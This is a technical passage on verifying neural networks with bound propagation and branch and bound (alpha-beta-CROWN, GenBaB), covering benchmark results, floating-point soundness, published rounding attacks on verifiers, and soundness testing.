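α,β-CROWN normally starts with a gradient-based attack. If that finds nothing, it runs a backward pass with CROWN's lines, optimises the lines as in α-CROWN, and then goes on to branch and bound. In every case it creates, it computes the bound with a backward pass that includes the β multipliers.

Speed was the main reason for dropping LP solvers from this loop. In a poster on their 2020 method, Xu and colleagues reported that CROWN was about 100 times as fast as an LP verifier. The difference matters more in branch and bound, which may have to bound millions of cases. A graphics processor can run the backward passes for thousands of cases at once, because every case uses the same weight matrices and only the lines and multipliers differ. LP solvers gain little from graphics processors.

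Optimising the lines closed most of the gap between the bounds from backward passes and those from linear programs, as the section on linear programs explained. This made the faster backward passes practical, since their speed would not have made up for much looser bounds. The 2020 verifier still had to call an LP solver occasionally because its backward passes could not detect contradictory splits. The multipliers in β-CROWN removed that need.

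Solvers are still useful in a few places. For small networks, the α,β-CROWN verifier computes the hidden ranges with α-CROWN and passes the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Such a solver can also run on the CPU, while the GPU works through the cases, to find cutting planes, which are inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any computation the network can perform. Both uses depend on the on-or-off states of ReLU, so they help little with tanh and sigmoid.

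A verifier can also use joint constraints during branch and bound without calling a solver. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes a verifier that uses PRIMA's constraints through a dual method on the GPU. The tighter bounds substantially reduce the number of splits, especially in larger networks.

### GenBaB

α,β-CROWN could at first split only ReLU neurons. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, extended it to other functions, including sigmoid and tanh. They presented the method, GenBaB, at the TACAS conference in 2025. It starts only if the initial optimised bounds leave the query undecided, and then repeats these steps:

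1. Take a batch of undecided cases from the pool.
2. In each case, choose a neuron and a cut point.
3. Create the two new cases, redraw the neuron's lines in each, and compute a new bound with multipliers for the splits.
4. Discard the cases that now have a proof, and return the others to the pool.

The loop ends when the pool is empty or time runs out. To save time, GenBaB updates only the range of the neuron it splits. All other hidden ranges keep their values from the initial pass, even though a split in an early layer could narrow the ranges in later ones.

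**Choosing the neuron.** The best neuron to split is the one whose split improves the bound most, but computing the new bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. It redraws the candidate's lines on each side of the cut and computes the new coefficient on its pre-activation, using bounds stored from earlier passes. It then substitutes a linear function of the inputs that it saved when it first computed the neuron's range, which avoids a backward pass through the earlier layers. Concretising the result gives the estimate. BaBSR, an older heuristic for ReLU networks, drops these linear terms instead of following them to the inputs, which makes its estimates less precise.

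To choose where to cut a neuron's input range, GenBaB uses a table that it computes once per network. The table covers ranges between −5 and 5 in steps of 0.01, about half a million pairs of endpoints l and u. For each pair, it stores the cut that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on both sides of the cut. The table takes up 4 MB and took 49 seconds to build for sigmoid and 55 seconds for tanh. During verification, GenBaB uses the cut stored for the range closest to the actual one, or the middle of the actual range if there is no valid entry.

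### GenBaB's results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues first used the eight MNIST networks from the PRIMA experiments, with the same radii and the same 100 images per network. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, which is the most that a sound verifier could prove.

| Network | DeepPoly | PRIMA | CROWN | Optimised lines | GenBaB | Upper limit |
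|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 30 | 53 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 43 | 73 | 63 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 38 | 56 | 49 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 30 | 51 | 65 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 38 | 61 | 18 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 39 | 68 | 24 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 18 | 52 | 44 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 16 | 30 | 55 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

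The table includes a comparison missing from the PRIMA paper. Optimised lines alone, without an LP or a joint constraint, verified more images than PRIMA on all eight networks. The choice between CROWN's and DeepPoly's lines also matters in trained networks. DeepPoly verified about twice as many images as CROWN on the tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons, but CROWN verified more than twice as many as DeepPoly on the tanh network with nine such layers.

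Most of the progress came before any splitting. Over all eight networks, plain CROWN verified 371 images. Optimising the lines raised this to 553, and splitting with GenBaB raised it to 585, leaving 181 undecided. On two of the networks, splitting added nothing. Shi and colleagues explain that the initial bounds on the remaining images are usually too loose for splitting to help, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness.

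Splitting helped much more on networks trained against attacks. The CIFAR-10 experiments used new networks trained this way and left out every image that plain CROWN could verify or that an attack could break. Each query ran on one graphics processor with a limit of 300 seconds. The table gives the number of images verified out of 100 at a radius of 1/255. "Basic splitting" uses an adapted BaBSR and always splits in the middle.

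| Network | Optimised lines | Basic splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid, 4 × 500 | 16 | 19 | 24 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 43 | 44 | 64 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 50 |
| Tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

PRIMA verified none of these images. At a radius of 8/255, GenBaB raised the count from 16 to 37 on a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, and from 11 to 19 on the tanh network of the same size.

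Nearly all of GenBaB's advantage over basic splitting comes from how it chooses the neuron. Changing only that choice, and still cutting in the middle, raises the total over the six networks from 180 to 251. The table of cuts adds only four more, so someone writing a verifier for sigmoid or tanh could cut in the middle and leave the table out. The table is more useful for other functions, such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, where it raised the count on one network from 74 to 82.

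Splitting brought smaller gains for LSTMs, which multiply the outputs of sigmoid and tanh units. The count rose from 82 to 84 on an MNIST model, and from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14 on two CIFAR-10 models.

### Results from VNN-COMP

α,β-CROWN also won the 2025 competition, with 1,566.9 points in the main track. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 1,430.2, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, third with 1,228.4. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation on graphics processors combined with branch and bound.

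None of the 25 benchmark sets lists tanh among its activations. Four combine sigmoid with ReLU and other operations. The table gives the number of queries settled by a proof or a counterexample:

| Benchmark set | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits under realistic distortions (dist-shift) | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71 | 54 |
| Database and streaming systems (nn4sys) | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 | 17 |
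| Power-grid planning (ml4acopf) | 69 | 63 | – | 39 | 17 |
| Object detection (yolo) | 72 | 61 | 52 | 40 | 71 |

These figures need some caution, partly because the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the nn4sys and yolo sets. NNV has the highest count on yolo, but one of its methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its count may include results that are not proofs. The table leaves out SobolBox, which bases its positive answers on sampling. All four sets mix sigmoid with other functions, so the figures are weak evidence about networks built entirely from S-shaped neurons.

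The 2025 ranking may already be out of date, because the organisers planned to present the next results on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### Signs that a stage is wasted

The clearest sign of wasted effort is an LP that returns the range it started with. In the example, this happens for y1 and y2, whose interval ranges are already exact. In deeper layers, a verifier can try LPs on a small sample of neurons and skip the rest if the ranges barely change. The sample should come from neurons with large coefficients in the final backward pass, since narrowing the ranges of other neurons hardly affects the output. If most LP calls time out, the network is probably too large for this stage.

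When the verifier optimises its bounding lines, it can compare the bound's improvement per round with the improvement still needed. On k, gradient steps leave the bound at 0.435, so the verifier should move on to a joint constraint or a split.

In branch and bound, it helps to track the worst bound among the undecided cases. One split that doesn't improve this bound is weak evidence of a problem, as the first cut on k showed. But if the bound hardly moves over many splits while the number of undecided cases keeps growing, the initial bounds were probably too loose, and tightening the hidden ranges would be a better use of time.

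Reducing the number of cases doesn't always save time. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, uses the bounds to discard parts of a case before splitting it further. According to figures collected on Wizwand's benchmark-tracking page, *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, Clip-and-Verify's most thorough setting cut the number of cases on nn4sys from 4.4 million to 2.1 million but raised the running time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. A lighter setting needed 2.3 million cases and 1,166 seconds. All three runs proved the same 194 properties.

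## Checking that a reported bound is sound

A verifier based on a correct method can still report "verified" for a false claim, because computers find tangent points, add numbers and solve linear programs only approximately, and the verifier's code may contain bugs.

### Rounding the tangent point

For tanh on [−2, 2], CROWN's upper line is tangent to the curve at x = 0.770. A search for this point returns a value slightly to one side of it, and which side keeps the bound sound depends on how the program constructs the line.

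Suppose the program draws the tangent at the value it found. The tangent at 0.76 is 0.021 below the curve at y = −2, so it isn't an upper bound. The tangent at 0.78 is flatter and stays above the curve on the whole range, so the program must round the tangent point up.

Now suppose the program fixes the line at the left end point and takes only the slope from the search. The slope at 0.78 is too small, and the line falls below the curve by 0.021 near y = 0.77. The slope at 0.76 is larger and gives a valid line, so here the program must round down.

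A program could also draw a line from the left end point to the curve at the value it found. The exact tangent is the steepest such line, so an error in either direction makes the line too flat. With 0.76 or 0.78, the line falls below the curve by only about 0.00004, but since neither rounding direction is safe, the program has to shift the line up.

Errors of this kind can produce false proofs. The pinned line with the slope from 0.78 gives f ≤ 1.516, so a verifier would report f ≤ 1.52 as proved, although f is 1.523 at the input (1, 0). An invalid line can also pass many tests before one fails. The tangent at 0.76 still gives a valid bound on f, because it is above the curve where f is largest. For the output z1 − 0.7·y1, however, it gives an upper bound of 0.415, while the true maximum is 0.436, at the input (−1, −1).

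The conditions for lower lines mirror those for upper lines. A tangent must touch the curve at a point further from 0 than −0.770, and a line that meets the curve at the right end of the interval must have the curve's slope at a point closer to 0 than −0.770.

Rounding in the safe direction loses very little precision. After eleven halvings, the search interval is 0.001 wide, and using its upper end raises the tangent by at most 0.002 at y = −2.

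A program can also check any finished line by computing the smallest valid offset for its slope, as SLiR does. The invalid pinned line has an offset of 0.184, but the smallest valid offset for its slope is 0.205.

### Rounding in the arithmetic

In single precision, each addition or multiplication has a relative error of up to u = 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006. According to *TAO* (2025), the relative error after m chained operations is at most mu/(1 − mu). In a sum of 1,024 products, each product goes through up to 1,024 roundings, so the total error can reach 0.006% of the sum of the products' absolute values. If large positive and negative products nearly cancel, this error can exceed the result.

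The usual remedy for floating-point error is outward rounding, where the program rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Jia and Rinard (2020) say in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that DeepZ and DeepPoly do this. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that stores every coefficient as an interval and rounds the endpoints outward. GPUPoly also widens every sum to cover the different results a network can give when the hardware adds the terms in a different order. These measures double memory use, more than double the number of operations, and prevent GPUPoly from using standard libraries for fast matrix multiplication.

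Many fast tools do not round outward. LeCates and Wu state that Luna's guarantees hold only "modulo floating-point rounding", and they describe existing state-of-the-art verifiers as working the same way.

Tanh needs extra care because a computer's tanh function is an approximation. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) describes a method that would also work here. Its verifier treats the stored weights as exact numbers, derives coefficients with exact fractions, and rounds outward when it converts them. For functions such as tanh, it uses MPFR, a library that can round in a chosen direction.

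For large batches, the same verifier interpolates linearly between tabulated values. With a grid spacing of h, the interpolation error is at most h²/8 times the largest absolute value of the second derivative. For tanh, that value is at most 0.77, so a spacing of 0.001 gives an error below 0.0000001, which the program can add to its upper bound. The program may use ordinary arithmetic to reject a candidate, but must use an outward-rounded bound to accept one.

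Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks of this kind. Without a separate model of the mathematical library, ESBMC gave 162 answers, all correct, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. In the same setting, CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also raised 121 false alarms. With a model of the musl library, PeSCo proved 19 true properties but also declared 27 false ones true, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

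### Published attacks

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that rounding errors can be exploited deliberately. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer solver, in three steps:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that the label is robust.
2. Use the verifier to find an allowed image where the margin is almost 0.
3. Change the pixels of that image randomly by tiny amounts, about 0.0000002 at a time, until the network's computed label changes.

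The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of convolution. Winograd convolution, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the successes. The largest computed margin that the random changes overcame was 0.00032, so very small margins are the main concern when verifying an ordinary trained network.

This attack did not work on CROWN because CROWN's bounds were too loose. It verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. But it failed when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves. In their network, the first class's score came from a ReLU whose pre-activation could reach 0 but not exceed it, and the second class's score was fixed at 0.0000001. CROWN proved that the ReLU was never active and that the second class always had the higher score. In actual runs, rounding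 errors pushed the first score above the second on all five implementations.

Verifying a slightly larger region or requiring a slightly larger margin may not be enough to cover rounding errors, because a network can multiply its scores, and the errors in them, by ten million. The extra margin has to come from a calculated bound on those errors.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that verifiers analyse the wrong network, because they bound the output in exact arithmetic while users run a floating-point version whose result can depend on the machine. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. An attacker can choose weights that exploit such a difference, so that the network changes its labels only on certain hardware. All the verifiers tested in the paper were vulnerable to attacks of this kind.

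Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem unless the deployed network used it too. GPUPoly's developers say their verifier covers every order of operations, but Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues also list CROWN among the methods that correctly bound the exact-arithmetic output. That is true of CROWN's mathematics, but hard to reconcile with LeCates and Wu's statement about current tools.

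Jia and Rinard suggest removing the discrepancy by deploying a network with simpler arithmetic, in which weights and activations are restricted to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding each result to the nearest permitted value eliminates the error.

### Safe bounds from a linear program

LP solvers introduce further errors because they accept points that slightly violate the constraints. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warns that a returned solution may not be optimal or may lie outside the feasible region, so a solver can reach the wrong verdict on a property. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and they acknowledged that soundness was therefore no longer guaranteed.

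A verifier can still get a safe bound from an inaccurate solver. Besides the maximum, the solver returns a dual solution, which has one multiplier for each constraint. Suppose the LP maximises c·v subject to Av ≤ b, and every variable in v has a lower and an upper limit. Then for any multipliers λ ≥ 0,

c·v ≤ λ·b + (c − Aᵀλ)·v.

The last term is a linear function over a box, so concretisation gives its maximum. As in β-CROWN, errors in the multipliers can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid. The verifier replaces any negative inequality multiplier with 0 (equation multipliers can have either sign) and computes the right-hand side with outward rounding. Neumaier and Shcherbina described safe bounds of this kind in 2004.

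For f with CROWN's lines, the exact multipliers of the two upper lines are both 1. If the solver returns 0.999 and 1.001 instead, then

f ≤ 0.3982 + 1.1632·x1 − 0.0012·x2 + 0.001·z1 − 0.001·z2.

The right-hand side is at most 1.5645 given the limits on the inputs and on z1 and z2. The exact multipliers give 1.5614, so the solver's error loosens the bound by only 0.0031.

The same calculation can confirm that an LP has no solution, a kind of result that DeepSRGR's proofs depend on. The verifier sets the objective to 0 and looks for multipliers that give a negative upper bound. If it finds them, no point satisfies the constraints, because any such point would have an objective value of 0, which is above the bound.

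*Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) checks a floating-point solver's results using exact fractions. If a check fails, the method increases the precision and tries again. The paper proves that, with enough precision and suitable tolerances, the floating-point solver follows the same steps as an exact one.

### Automated proofs of line rules

Even with safe rounding, a bound can be unsound if its formula is wrong. In their 2025 work on DNN certifiers, Singh and colleagues built ProveSound, a tool that checks whether a line rule is sound for every input range and every network up to a chosen layer size.

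ProveSound represents a neuron and its predecessors by symbols instead of particular numbers. It assumes the predecessors' bounds are valid, applies the rule, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether the new bounds must also be valid. Z3 returns either a proof or a counterexample.

Proving DeepPoly's rule for ReLU took about 1.5 seconds, and finding a randomly inserted bug in it took less than 0.1 seconds. Proving the rule for weighted sums, with up to 2,048 neurons in a layer, took about 15 minutes.

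ProveSound doesn't prove rules for sigmoid or tanh. Users can write these rules in its language, but checking their soundness involves the exponential function and may be undecidable. It can prove rules for the piecewise-linear substitutes HardSigmoid and HardTanh, whose DeepPoly rules took 2.2 and 3.0 seconds. For true S-shaped functions, a user has to rely on proofs by hand, such as the geometric arguments for CROWN's and DeepPoly's lines, and on checking the offset of every line the verifier uses.

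An automatic check makes it safe to accept rules from an unreliable source. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) had a language model write the rules. Their program repairs syntax errors, measures how far each rule is from being sound, and sends the best failed attempt back to the model with a counterexample. It accepts a rule only when ProveSound has proved it sound. Their worked example is a DeepPoly rule for HardSigmoid. They say the literature had no sound rule for this function, but Singh and colleagues had already reported a proof of one.

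A rule that has been proved sound can still be implemented incorrectly, because the proof concerns single neurons while fast programs process whole layers. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, give the example of multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n table. The program can apply the numbers to the rows or to the columns, and both versions run without an error, but only one is correct. When all the numbers are equal, as the slopes of z1 and z2 are in the example network, both versions give the same result, so a test on that network would miss the bug. Their tool, Neuton, translates rules into code automatically, and they prove that the translation preserves the rules' meaning.

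### Planted counterexamples

VNN-COMP penalises wrong answers, but only if the organisers can tell that they are wrong. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported every property in one benchmark set as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) get around this by training networks to have known counterexamples. For each chosen input, they pick a random point near the edge of the allowed region and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they train the network to resist attacks elsewhere in the region, so that a verifier's initial search is unlikely to find the planted point. They keep a counterexample only if neither a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each nor a second set of attacks finds it.

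The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, 18 of them in tanh networks and 11 in sigmoid networks. It also includes ordinary inputs without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every claim is false.

The tests exposed errors in three established verifiers:

| Network | Planted counterexamples | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, radius 0.5 | 9 | α,β-CROWN 9, NeuralSAT 9 |
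| Tanh, larger inputs | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |
| Vision transformer, smaller inputs | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 9 |
| Vision transformer, larger inputs | 10 | Marabou (2023 version) 10 |

(The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for splitting neurons. When they split the input region instead, they gave 6 and 3 false proofs.)

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use auto_LiRPA, which assumed that average-pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps, and silently returned wrong bounds when they did. The developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share a library. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, though its developers suspect its connection to the solver Gurobi. The 2024 version made no false claims on the tanh networks but didn't support the transformers.

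A verifier can pass this benchmark and still have bugs, because timeouts and "unknown" answers also count as passing. The version that Kaulen and colleagues describe for the 2025 competition uses only ReLU, so developers whose verifiers support sigmoid and tanh should also run the original benchmark.

### A checklist for reading a result

- Check the exact region and specification. Note the norm, the radius, any clipping of pixel values, and whether the proof covers every rival class or only one. A radius of 8/255 on scaled pixels becomes a different radius if the network rescales its inputs.
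- Look for the share of undecided cases. Time-outs, memory failures and "unknown" answers should appear separately from counterexamples, and the total should include images that the researchers removed beforehand.
- Compare the hardware and time limits. A tool with a graphics processor and five minutes per query has an advantage over one with a single processor core and one minute. Also check which lines and software versions each tool used.
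- Find out how the tool handles rounding, and compare the smallest proved margin with the possible numerical error.
- Try to violate the bound with sampled inputs, and use a gradient search as well. For the false bound f ≤ 1.516, only about one random input in 3,200 is a counterexample, so 1,000 random samples would miss it about three times in four. The gradient search from (0.5, 0.5) finds one in two steps. Comparing hidden neurons with their ranges and lines during the same runs can show where the error began.
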